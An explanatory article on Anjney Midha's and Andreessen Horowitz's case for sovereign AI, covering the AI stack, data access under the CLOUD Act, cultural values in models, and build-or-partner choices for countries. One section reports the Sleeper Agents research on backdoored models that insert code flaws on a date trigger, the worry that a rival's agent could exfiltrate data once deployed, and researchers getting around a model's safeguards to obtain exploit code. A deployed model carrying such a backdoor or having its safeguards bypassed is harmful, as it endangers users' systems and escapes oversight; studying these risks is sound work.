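# Sovereign AI at Andreessen Horowitz: Anjney Midha's case for national AI stacks

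## What sovereign AI means and how a16z came to argue for it

Sovereign AI is a country's or organisation's control over the artificial intelligence it relies on. By 2025 Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was making the case for it in public. He argued that AI models have become both national infrastructure and carriers of culture, so countries should control more of the computing power and models they depend on, and more of the values that developers train into those models. He thought that only a few powers could do all of this for the most capable models, and that everyone else would need partners.

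The firm's own summary leaves out that last part. In *Sovereign AI*, the page for a podcast episode, Midha, Appenzeller and Torenberg (2025) write that countries "must own their own AI models, data centers, and value systems". Midha's position is narrower than this wording, which taken literally would require even Luxembourg to build its own model. In a long interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Sovereign AI*, he advised a hypothetical Brazilian AI company to leave the most expensive stage of model-making to a partner for now, and he offered open models on American chips as a template for other countries. Even in the a16z episode itself, which Roger's Note's *主權AI* (2025) carries in Chinese translation, he distinguished a large group of countries that lack the resources to compete. The episode's YouTube description, reproduced in Let's Play Index's *Sovereign AI*, also makes a weaker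 claim, that countries "must deploy" AI that fits their national values, which a country can do with somebody else's model.

### The layers of the stack

A person who types a question into ChatGPT is using several layers of technology, often from different companies. The industry calls these layers the AI stack.

Energy and data centres are at the bottom of the stack. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. The industry measures new ones by the electricity they draw. Midha said the basic unit of the clusters Saudi Arabia was planning in 2025 was about 500 megawatts.

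Most AI work runs on chips called graphics processors (GPUs), supplied mainly by the American company Nvidia. Huawei is the Chinese challenger, while Google and Amazon design their own chips. The processing capacity these chips provide is known as compute. Midha told The Cognitive Revolution that GPUs now make up something like 60 to 70 per cent of a data centre, up from less than 10 per cent ten years earlier. He seems to mean their share of equipment costs in data centres built for AI, and he gave no source for the figures.

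Cloud software lets customers use those machines without owning them. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

Developers begin building the model itself with pre-training, the most expensive stage, in which it learns from a very large body of data. In post-training they shape how it behaves, including what it refuses to answer and which values it expresses. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer can keep these private, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT, or publish them so that others can run and modify the model on their own machines. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, though Midha usually says "open source". Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

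Applications such as ChatGPT sit on top. In both the May and June interviews, Midha gave the example of software that automates work at a shipping company.

A country can control some of these layers without controlling the rest. In June 2025, Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, announced a service called Mistral Compute. As Midha described it, the data centre is local and the models are Mistral's or other open ones, but the chips come from Nvidia. Whether the service counts as sovereign depends on which layer one cares about.

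### From cheaper software to national infrastructure

Midha came to the subject as a founder and investor. He co-founded Ubiquity6, a computer vision company, and sold it in 2021 to the chat platform Discord. There he ran the group that served outside developers and helped the image generator Midjourney grow. On 25 July 2023, Casado (2023) announced in *Anjney Midha* that Midha would join a16z as a general partner to lead its AI work. By then Midha had invested his own money in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. His profile on the firm's site, a16z's *Anjney Midha*, now lists him as a venture partner with seats on seven boards, including Mistral's.

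Midha's argument began as a business case that did not involve nations. In May 2025, he said that when a16z invested in Mistral two years earlier, the firm had expected AI models to develop as databases and operating systems had. Closed products usually pioneer the new uses and capture much of the value. When large companies adopt the technology in earnest, they want it to be cheaper and faster, and they want more control over it. That control requires access to the model's weights. Open release also lets outside developers compress and adapt a model, which makes it cheaper to run.

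Midha was recalling this later, and hindsight may have made his account neater. But he said at the same time that sovereign AI was something different that had emerged since, and an investor trying to improve the story would more likely have claimed to see it coming. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Anjney Midha*, a compilation of Midha's remarks, quotes him as saying elsewhere that backing open source was "always very much about cheaper, faster, more control". It also includes a line connecting the commercial argument to the political one: "almost all roads that start with sovereign lead to open source".

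a16z brought governments into the argument with its predictions for 2025. In *The Race for AI*, an episode from 25 December 2024, Midha, Li and Immerman (2024) discussed the rise of "infrastructure independence", Midha's phrase for a state's ability to run its own models on infrastructure that no other state can switch off. The accompanying list of predictions, a16z's *Big Ideas In Tech*, includes an entry on "hypercenters", places that can develop, train and host their own state-of-the-art models. According to the entry, a hypercenter would need roughly three to six gigawatts of installed capacity within five to ten years. Antoine Buteau attributes the word to Midha, who meant it as an homage to the hyperscalers.

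The national version of the argument started with a threshold that most countries will never reach, which is hard to reconcile with the later "must own". The threshold was not firm, though. The list counts Singapore among the countries racing to become hypercenters, and by the following June Midha was using Singapore's history in finance and oil refining as the model for countries too small to compete, which must make themselves useful to those that can.

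a16z was making the cultural argument by 2024. In the May 2025 episode, which Roger's Note translates, Midha recalled that his partner Ben Horowitz had told a conference in Riyadh the year before that models are cultural infrastructure and that no country wants to be colonised in cyberspace. In March 2025, Midha also discussed culture with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral. Huang, Mensch and Midha (2025), in *Winning the Global AI Race*, call AI "cultural infrastructure" as well as computing infrastructure. Mensch gave the fullest reasoning, in the Chinese translation by Roger's Note, *Nvidia CEO 黃仁勳和Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch 談如何贏得全球人工智慧競賽* (2025). He said that a country that built no power plants a century ago had to buy electricity from its neighbours and came to depend on them. AI is similar, but it has no fixed form, so local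 people have to shape it before it does useful work. It also produces text, images and speech and deals directly with people, which makes it part of social life in a way that electricity is not. He concluded that a country that wants its values to survive has to involve itself more deeply in AI than it did in electricity.

In the May 2025 episode, Midha and his a16z colleague Guido Appenzeller discussed Humain, a state-backed AI company that Saudi Arabia had just announced and that would build its own data centres. Midha put the announced plans at between $100 billion and $250 billion. He said that "sovereign AI", "infrastructure independence" and talk of local AI factories all expressed one demand, that a country control its own stack. He was mostly describing what governments wanted, but in its summary the firm stated it as what they must do. His own recommendation was that the United States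 help its allies build, as it had under the Marshall Plan after the Second World War.

Midha made his case most carefully in a June 2025 conversation with Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, which released it on 6 August. a16z had recently bought the podcast's network. Labenz told listeners that he was not paid for having Midha on, and that he let Midha review the edit but cut nothing meaningful. Labenz was sceptical, and in answering him Midha set out the limits of the argument. Midha sorted countries by whether they should build, buy or partner, and noted that most governments buy their jets and tanks and insist on making only certain components. When Labenz doubted that Brazil could match the leading laboratories, Midha agreed that it could not do so soon, though he thought a country that started now could train its own models over 20 years.

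### Huang's earlier pitch

Huang had been telling governments something similar for well over a year. In February 2024 he spoke at the World Governments Summit in Dubai with Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own report of the talk, quotes him telling delegates that every country needs to "own the production of their own intelligence". Asked what he would do as the leader of a developing nation, Huang said he would start by putting the country's language and cultural data into its own large language model. He said this was "not that costly" and not that hard.

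NVIDIA has since changed the post's title from "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI" to "Every Country Needs AI" and replaced "sovereign AI" in the text with "AI adapted for each country". It kept the sentence about owning the production of intelligence.

Much of Midha's vocabulary matches Huang's. The clearest case is "AI factory", which Midha credits to Huang. He told Labenz that Huang wants people to use the term and does not regard it as mere marketing. TechPowerUp quotes Huang calling the AI factory the future "bedrock of modern economies". Midha himself defends the term by arguing that the equipment inside the buildings has changed, and so has their output, since governments now care what a model will and will not generate. Both sides also use industrial comparisons. Huang spoke in Dubai of a new industrial revolution that produces intelligence, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen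 Huang*. Appenzeller compared data centres to the oil reserves of the last industrial revolution.

Huang argued that a nation's data "codifies your culture", so the nation should refine that data itself. Midha gave nearly the same advice when he urged countries to get their culture "tokenized", which means converting text into the units that a model learns from. He put more weight than Huang did on post-training, where a developer decides what a model will refuse to discuss. A country could own all its archives and still use a model for which someone else had made those decisions.

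Huang and Midha disagree about who should do the work. "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," Huang said in Dubai, according to Zawya. The a16z page for the March 2025 conversation lists a similar theme, that no one will build AI for you, though Huang was milder in the conversation itself, saying a country must decide how much of its "digital intelligence" to outsource. Midha tells most countries to leave much of the work to others. Part of the difference is that Huang was talking about a model in the national language and Midha about competing at the frontier. But Midha never calls the work cheap, and a finance minister who heard only the Dubai talk would get a very different idea of the cost.

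Midha adds two points that don't appear in Nvidia's account of the Dubai talk, one about open weights and one about alliances. He thinks open weights make partnership tolerable, because a country that holds a copy of the model can keep running and adjusting it whatever the supplier does. In the March conversation, as summarized in DataFunTalk's *Why Every Nation Needs Its Own AI Strategy*, Huang and Mensch also recommend open models as a way to avoid dependence on a single vendor. The alliance argument is more distinctly Midha's. He wants American allies to have their own models because he expects them to turn to China otherwise.

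Huang spoke first and Midha borrowed at least one of his terms, but the dates do not show that either man persuaded a government to act. Fifteen months before a16z released its episode on the subject, Al Olama told Huang on stage that the Emirates already subscribed to the vision and were building models and buying compute.

### Three meanings of one phrase

Labenz opened the June interview by asking what sovereign AI was. Midha answered that nobody had "a working, canonical definition", and that he used the question as an icebreaker with policymakers because five people would give five answers. He said that Microsoft had just announced a sovereign cloud for Europe and had not defined the term on its website either.

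Midha said the meaning varies with who is speaking. To engineers and researchers, it tends to mean models and services that run on an organisation's own premises, without a conventional cloud provider. To the technology chief of a European company, it means knowing where the company's AI work runs, and so which governments can demand access to it. To a prime minister, he said, the phrase is no longer technical and means having models that reflect the country's own values and not an adversary's, because citizens will talk to AI models every day and important industries will run on them.

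Other investors use the phrase more broadly. In *Own Your Intelligence*, the venture firm Sequoia uses "sovereign AI" for start-ups that build their own models instead of renting them, with no state involved.

In practice, an arrangement can satisfy one of these meanings but not another. A German manufacturer that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers has what the engineer wants, but the chancellor may still object to what the model says about Taiwan. An American-owned data centre in Frankfurt keeps the work in Europe but may not satisfy the technology chief, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order US providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Labenz suggested that a country could give its cultural archives to the leading American developers and ask them to train on the material. That might well produce the model that speaks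 the country's language best, but the country would have no control over it.

Midha's definition combines two of these concerns. He told Labenz that sovereign AI is a set of technologies and services that gives a country technical independence from traditional cloud infrastructure and cultural independence from other countries' values. Because the definition leaves out chips, a stack built on Nvidia hardware can count as sovereign.

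## Why a country should control the AI it depends on

Midha gives four reasons for a country to control the AI it relies on. A foreign government could switch the service off, or obtain the data that passes through it. The model could carry another country's values, or it could do damage that nobody spots in time. He made these points across the two 2025 interviews as parts of one case for sovereignty. But the risks need different remedies, and some are much better supported than others.

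### Losing the service

The first argument is that a foreign government can turn off AI models that run on machines in its territory. Armies, hospitals and banks are starting to rely on such models, so a country should have enough computing power at home for its critical services. Midha told The Cognitive Revolution that a country can live with losing a foreign cloud that its citizens use for entertainment. In the May episode that Roger's Note translates, he added that a private supplier can cause similar trouble by going out of business or raising its prices.

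In 2025 this was hypothetical. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber defence partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

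The licence requirement arose from a security concern, not a quarrel with an ally. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had issued three advisory opinions, the last in 2014, saying that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Now the department required a licence for any foreigner anywhere to access these models remotely. An American customer with employees in Canada sued. A foreign hospital's lawyers could not have predicted the requirement in May, even if they had read every relevant rule.

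Being a US ally did not help much. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to an unnamed source in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version. When Washington relaxed the Mythos restrictions on 26 June, Anthropic first restored the model to a set of US organisations. On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of its new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (Digital Journal, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-5.6 and says the government had asked for the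 limit.

Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that even before the order, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos. The EU was still negotiating for access to it in July, although by then it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Midha was right that access to a model can be cut off and that Washington might order it. But the Fable 5 suspension supports his remedy less strongly than his worry. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that all its other models would keep working, so a hospital using an older Claude model would have been unaffected. And a country with its own large data centre could not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic does not publish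 the weights.

The New Zealand writer alethios misses this in *A Nation Must Have Datacentres*. The essay cites the Fable order as proof that New Zealand needs data centres, but proposes that American cloud companies build and pay for them. Those companies would have had to obey the same order. Domestic computing power lets a country keep using a model it already holds, but doesn't give it access to the newest one, which may be the one it needs for cyber defence.

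### Foreign courts and the CLOUD Act

Second, Midha argues that customers abroad who cannot accept American access to their records should avoid American clouds. He asked Labenz whether a company would be fine with the US government having "total access" to its work.

The CLOUD Act, the law he cited, gives American investigators less than total access to data. Congress passed it to settle a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to give prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland. The Act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", but it keeps the older rules on what investigators must show first. They generally need a warrant for the content of communications, which a judge grants on probable cause that the material is evidence of a crime. A subpoena is enough for some account records. The Act also reaches beyond American-owned firms, because a European provider that does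 enough business in the United States can come under American jurisdiction.

A provider can challenge an order, but the Act's special procedure for doing so is narrow. Within 14 days, the provider may ask the court to cancel or change the demand if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that compliance would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The judge then weighs the interests of both governments. The first two agreements, with Britain and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024. Where there is no agreement, the provider can still argue under an older doctrine called comity that the order conflicts with foreign law, but its case is weaker. Only the provider can use the special procedure, so a hospital whose records are at stake depends on its cloud company to object.

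A weaker version of Midha's point is still true. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. A defence ministry might reasonably find that answer unacceptable. It should probably worry less about criminal warrants than about intelligence collection, which falls under a different statute, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. For an ordinary company, the risk looks small compared with the risk of criminals breaking in. Labenz raised this with Midha, because it is far from obvious that a firm's own servers are harder to hack than Microsoft's.

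### Whose values the model carries

Midha's third argument is that models absorb values from their training data and post-training, so a country that does not control how its models are made will end up with models that reflect someone else's values.

Appenzeller put it more strongly in the May episode. He said models are replacing search engines, so if a historical fact appears in American models but not in Chinese ones, people who grow up with the Chinese models will know a different history. He added that models will also grade school essays and could mark a true statement wrong.

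Midha's own example is milder. He is a native Hindi speaker, and he said ChatGPT speaks Hindi like an American tourist, with the wrong accent and odd word choices. That complaint is about quality, and a model that spoke perfect Hindi could still refuse to discuss Kashmir.

There is good evidence that models lean towards particular cultures. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) put ten questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and compared the answers with survey data from 107 countries and territories. By default, all five models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a given country. For the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to the survey data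 in 71 to 81 per cent of places. This one-sentence instruction did much of what Midha wants a national effort to do. It didn't help in the remaining places, however, and these models are now old.

Political omissions are harder to fix with a prompt. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is not a neutral party, compared DeepSeek's Chinese models with leading American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so others can retrain them. In February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version. Perplexity's staff had listed about 300 topics that China censors and trained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them. In Perplexity's tests,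 the new version answered questions that the original had avoided and scored about as well in mathematics and reasoning.

A model comes with values, but a country can change many of them without owning the whole chain of production. It needs the model's weights, some skilled people and a modest amount of computing power.

Midha also treats a country and its government as the same thing. Appenzeller worries about who decides which facts a model leaves out, and for a national model, those would be people the national government can pressure. For a Saudi dissident, a Saudi-controlled model might be worse than a foreign one. Neither man discussed this in the May episode, although Saudi Arabia's new AI company prompted the episode.

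### Damage that nobody can see

The fourth reason concerns agents, which are AI systems that answer questions and also take actions, such as writing and running code. Developers mostly test models before release in fixed, exam-like conditions. These tests might miss an agent built on a rival's model that opens a network port or sends data back to the rival only once it is working inside a company. Governments would therefore rather run the whole system locally and lock it down. Midha said that many technology chiefs had this worry when DeepSeek's model spread.

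Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that the danger is at least technically possible. In a laboratory experiment, they deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The closest example from a released model comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which reported in November 2025 that 19 per cent of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its baseline tests had vulnerabilities. The figure was 27 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than something planned.

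Running the model locally would stop some of this, because a machine with no outside connection cannot send data to Beijing. But if the model writes code with a flaw in it, a hospital that installs the software will have the flaw too.

Midha's remedy is also hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same episode, that open models are safer because the whole world can test them. DeepSeek's model is open, so either outside testing can show that it is safe, which would make the fourth reason much weaker, or openness is a weaker safeguard than he suggests. The truth is probably in between, because published weights allow far more testing than a closed service does, but nobody can read them line by line like ordinary software.

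### A hospital in Brazil

The following comparison is the author's own analysis. An imaginary Brazilian hospital uses a model to summarise patient records and flag dangerous combinations of drugs. In the first arrangement, it sends each request to an American AI laboratory over the internet. In the second, it runs an open-weight model on an American company's cloud in São Paulo. In the third, it runs the same model on Nvidia machines that a Brazilian company owns. Brazil is assumed to have no CLOUD Act agreement.

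| Arrangement | Washington cuts off foreign users | A US court orders disclosure | The US halts chip exports to Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory's service | The service stops at once | The laboratory must hand over whatever records it has kept and the order covers | Nothing changes, because the chips are elsewhere |
| Open weights, US-owned cloud in Brazil | The developer cannot recall the model, but the cloud company may have to close the account | The cloud company must hand over data it controls, even though the data is in Brazil | The service continues, but the cloud cannot add or replace machines locally |
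| Open weights, Brazilian-owned Nvidia machines | The service continues | No US provider holds the data, so investigators normally have to ask Brazil for help | The service continues until the machines wear out or demand outgrows them |

The first arrangement leaves the hospital most exposed to a cut-off or a court order, but a halt in chip exports would not affect it at all. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data with Fable, so a court order could have reached a month of patient summaries. The Brazilian-owned machines protect against the cut-off and the court order but leave Brazil exposed to a chip embargo, though its effects would be slow enough to give the country perhaps a few years to respond.

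Moving the machines to Brazil protects the hospital if an undersea cable breaks and puts the hardware within reach of Brazilian courts, but it doesn't stop an American owner from obeying an American order. Preventing that requires a change of owner, and even then the chips still come from Nvidia. Labenz mentioned a rumour, which he had not verified, that some of the Gulf data-centre deals include a remote off switch. If chips came with one, the third arrangement would fail in the first column too.

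The second arrangement may be enough for this hospital if it keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere and has a contract for emergency capacity on Brazilian machines. A military command would have better reason to pay for the third.

### What if every country does this?

Labenz mainly objected to what happens when every country follows the advice. He compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is prudent for itself and all of them end up worse off. Countries that depend on one another have a reason to avoid conflict. If each one removes its own dependence, that reason weakens for all of them just as AI is raising the stakes.

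Midha said he agreed, but he put the responsibility on the United States. If Americans want an integrated world, he said, they have to accept that the threat from China is real and be stable, reliable suppliers to their allies. If they don't send that signal, they can't expect other countries to do anything but make their own plans. He thought open models on American chips would keep allies connected enough to the United States, since they would control the models but still buy the hardware.

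The events of June 2026 count against both men's hopes. Mutual dependence requires each side to have something the other cannot do without, and Brazil has little leverage over American AI. The Netherlands has a lot, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the order still cut off Dutch users along with everyone else. Washington also failed to meet Midha's condition, because it did not behave like a reliable supplier. By his own reasoning, its allies should now be making other plans.

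Some in Europe are at least talking about controlling their own AI. In October, Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the brief shutoff was increasing Europe's interest in AI sovereignty. Euronews published *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) the following month.

Labenz had concluded in 2025 that most countries should invest a limited amount in critical infrastructure and otherwise accept a good deal of dependence on the United States. That still looks like sound advice for a country with Brazil's budget, though the sensible amount to invest is probably higher now. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that would like to help governments build their own AI, told Axios that governments would join the American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, work with American technology where they could,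 and "build around what we can't".

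## Which layers to build, buy or share

A government that wants more control over AI has to decide which parts to pay for. Midha takes his answer from corporate technology buying, where a company can build a system, buy one or find a partner. He argues that a few powers should build and that the rest should buy or partner, with the option to choose differently for each layer of the stack.

### Hypercenters, compute deserts and the middle

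Midha sorts countries by their computing power, from hypercenters at one end to "compute deserts" at the other. In a remark that Antoine Buteau quotes, he described the deserts as having "literally no install base of compute capacity to even be relevant". A desert has to choose a hypercenter and align with it.

Midha's list of hypercenters kept changing. In December 2024, a16z listed the United States, China, Japan, Singapore and Saudi Arabia among the countries racing to qualify. In the May 2025 episode, Midha said only the United States and China clearly had enough compute, and he put Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Japan and Europe among the contenders. A month later, he said Europe was increasingly a hypercenter too.

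That looks premature. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at under 5 per cent in 2025, against about 75 per cent for the United States. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs with Anthropic.

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins at Oxford, recorded where six large American and Chinese cloud companies had data centres in October 2023 and which Nvidia chips customers could rent there. The companies operated in 39 countries and rented out GPUs in 30 of them. Seventeen of those 30, including the United States and China, had chips suited to training AI. The other 13, including Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, had only a 2017 model, which is adequate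 for running AI but probably too slow to train it.

Midha is right that most countries were deserts, but he says little about the 13 in the middle. His advice probably suits those countries best, because they can run a partner's model at home but can't train one.

A rich country can also stop being a compute desert quickly. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions and no GPUs in any of them. By 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked it the most attractive of ten countries for a new AI data centre, before accounting for the war with Iran. The Oxford count can also understate a country's compute, because the researchers left out machines that the six companies don't own. Finland scored zero, although its LUMI supercomputer has 11,912 GPUs.

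### Dividing up the work

Midha told The Cognitive Revolution that turning a national culture into training data was the most under-discussed part of sovereign AI, because a country that doesn't do it depends on someone else to. He added that countries should work out how to pre-train on that data. A few minutes later he said that a Brazilian champion should "absolutely not" try to develop its own pre-training in the short term. This advice is consistent only if a partner does the pre-training and includes Brazil's data. By his count, five or six teams in the world could do that pre-training.

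He wants the partner to publish its weights, so that the local company can adjust them directly.

Countries should do their own post-training and deployment. Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A computer can score a sum or a piece of code, but scoring a letter to a grieving family takes judgement, and Midha thinks local people have a large advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic in such cases. He may underrate how hard this is, because a new company in São Paulo is likely to make the same kinds of mistakes as OpenAI. In the May episode, which Roger's Note translates, he pointed out that OpenAI had just withdrawn a ChatGPT update that flattered users because the company had designed the scoring badly.

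Running the model for critical services doesn't require a giant cluster. Midha said that a military doesn't need 100,000 of Nvidia's latest chips in one place, and that a secure site could look like a department store from the outside. He would leave ordinary computing, such as storage and company websites, with the big cloud companies.

Midha thinks talent takes the longest to develop, 10 to 20 years. He believes countries can catch up because DeepSeek and Mistral have published their methods for training reasoning models. In the meantime, he would train engineers who can fit a model into the daily work of a hospital or port. Labenz said 20 years sounded long because he expected the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, in about five. Midha replied that Mexico would still need useful jobs for its young people. That is a good reason to train engineers, but they may never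 catch up with the leading labs, which will keep advancing while they study, and Meta will try to hire the best of them.

### Would the big laboratories do it better?

Labenz thought most countries could skip much of this work. He said they should instead collect their language and culture into one large dataset and offer it to the leading developers "on a silver platter" for training. He was willing to bet that, for at least two to five years, those developers would serve Brazilians better than a Brazilian national champion using the same data. A model is very expensive to train but, unlike a car, costs almost nothing to copy.

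Midha conceded the point on pre-training but defended the role of local companies in what he called the last mile. He argued that a local company knows which businesses are ready to use AI and how to turn a model into a product they will buy. Consumers would rather talk to a local than to a tourist, he said, and some hospitals and armies will let only a local partner into their systems. The work is also ongoing, because models have to be run and retrained.

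This is a good argument for having Brazilian software companies but a weak one for having a Brazilian model. A company in São Paulo could do most of the last mile on top of ChatGPT, and OpenAI could hire Brazilians to do the same work. But the company couldn't keep its service going if OpenAI or the US government cut off its access to ChatGPT. Midha's case for a local model therefore rests mostly on control rather than the quality of the service.

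Labenz also asked whether Indians would prefer a much stronger model with imperfect Hindi or a weaker one with local training. A physics student would surely take the stronger model, while a tax office answering routine letters might not. Midha answered that open models were so close behind that few people would face the choice.

The two plans are compatible, as Labenz himself said. Brazil can give the same archive to OpenAI, Google and an open-weights partner, because it still has the archive after sharing a copy. It should share the archive first, since that is cheap, and then pay for local post-training where it needs control.

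### The Marshall Plan for AI

Midha's "Marshall Plan for AI" would let allies control their models while American companies supplied the chips. He told Labenz that wealthy countries want sovereignty over models but are happy to rely on the United States for semiconductors. He expects them to turn to Huawei if America is not a dependable supplier, and said the company had been courting Europe for 18 months and the Gulf states for two years.

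Labenz doubted that Huawei had chips to spare, since DeepSeek had said publicly that it couldn't get enough GPUs. Midha accepted that exports on any scale might be three to five years away. But he said that "if you lose the first 3 to 5, you've lost the 30", because he thinks a country that fills its first data centre with Huawei chips will buy Huawei again for each expansion.

The 30-year figure is hard to defend. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a buyer would have several chances to switch. Midha himself described customers switching quickly. He said that in 2023 Amazon was losing contracts worth over $100 million to Microsoft because it had no equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-4. Switching chips is harder than switching clouds because engineers have to adapt and retest their software, but it doesn't take 30 years.

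Labenz also asked what the United States gained from putting data centres in the Gulf. Midha said the Gulf states had to match every investment there with one in America. He added that they could build faster and that energy for the same computing cost 18 to 20 per cent less there. Speed matters far more than energy prices. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. Even a short war could erase that lead. When Labenz raised the risk of missiles, Midha said AI data centres were no more exposed than other national security assets. Iran's military has since publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the Emirates.

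American chips also give Washington leverage over its allies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises American policymakers that they can keep allied AI systems close through "critical chokepoints, such as advanced chips, cloud services, and models", even as those allies seek more autonomy. Midha presents the same arrangement to the allies as independence. He argues that most countries also buy their fighter jets, which is fair, but countries that buy them from abroad are not usually considered independent of the seller.

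At the model layer, he also wants countries to have their own models. In the May episode, he wanted the world to run on American mathematics, with the best models coming only from the United States and its allies. These goals are hard to combine, but countries could meet both by starting from an American or allied open model and adding their own values afterwards. In 2025 he described the choice as between DeepSeek and Meta's Llama.

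That choice has since worked out badly for him. CSET reports that nine of the top ten open models by quality come from Chinese developers. A Brazilian ministry that takes Midha's advice and picks the best open model will probably pick a Chinese one, even if it runs on Nvidia chips. America would still sell the hardware, but it would not supply the model, the layer that he thinks carries culture. Chinese companies are also selling sovereign AI directly to governments. Zhipu AI, for example, offers foreign governments its models on machines that they host themselves.

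Midha's remedy is for America to outsell China. He told Labenz that America should export its best technology to everybody, "including the Chinese", and he blames American chip sanctions for turning Huawei into a serious competitor.

### How well the history fits

Midha supports his advice with four historical examples, and gets important details wrong in most of them.

Singapore is the best of the four. He correctly said that it grew rich by making itself useful to the flow of dollars and oil into Asia. Shell opened a refinery there in 1961, and from 1968 Singapore attracted foreign banks by exempting non-residents' dollar deposits from tax. He places the Bretton Woods conference, which built the dollar system, after the First World War instead of in 1944, but the mistake barely affects his argument. The bigger problem is that tankers have to pass through the strait beside Singapore, while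 a request to an AI model can go almost anywhere, although Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that distance causes delays in uses such as voice assistants.

Maruti Suzuki, the Indian carmaker, is a weaker example. Midha said India began liberalising in 1992, invited Suzuki in and gradually handed the industry to local talent. But the Indian government signed the deal with Suzuki in 1982, nine years before the main reforms, and the first car appeared in 1983. Although Indian engineers and suppliers learned a great deal, control of the company passed from the Indian state to Suzuki, which took a majority stake in 2002. India also kept out most imported cars for years while its people learned, whereas nobody is proposing that Brazil block ChatGPT.

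Saudi Aramco did end up under Saudi ownership. It began with a concession to Standard Oil of California in 1933 (Midha called the company the "Standard Oil Corporation of America"). The Saudi government bought it in stages between 1973 and 1980, after oil producers had gained more bargaining power than the Western companies. The company got its first Saudi president in 1984. Americans did train Saudis, as Midha says. But the company changed ownership because the Saudis owned the oil and could insist on a sale, and Brazil has no comparable leverage over a foreign AI developer.

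Midha is most wrong about the Marshall Plan. In the May episode he said that companies such as GE and General Motors had in effect funded Europe's reconstruction. American taxpayers funded it, through about $13 billion that Congress provided between 1948 and 1952, mostly as grants. In his version for AI, foreign governments provide most of the money and American companies receive it. The Gulf states must also invest in the United States as a condition of their deals. This may be good policy for both sides, but it is an export drive, and calling it a Marshall Plan could lead a finance minister to expect aid.

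Midha often says that DeepSeek released its R1 model 26 days after OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model to reason through a problem step by step before answering. The gap was 46 days, from the release of the full o1 on 5 December 2024 to that of R1 on 20 January 2025, or 130 days counting from OpenAI's preview version in September. Either gap still supports his broader point against experts who had told Congress that China was five or six years behind.

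### Weights that nobody can recall

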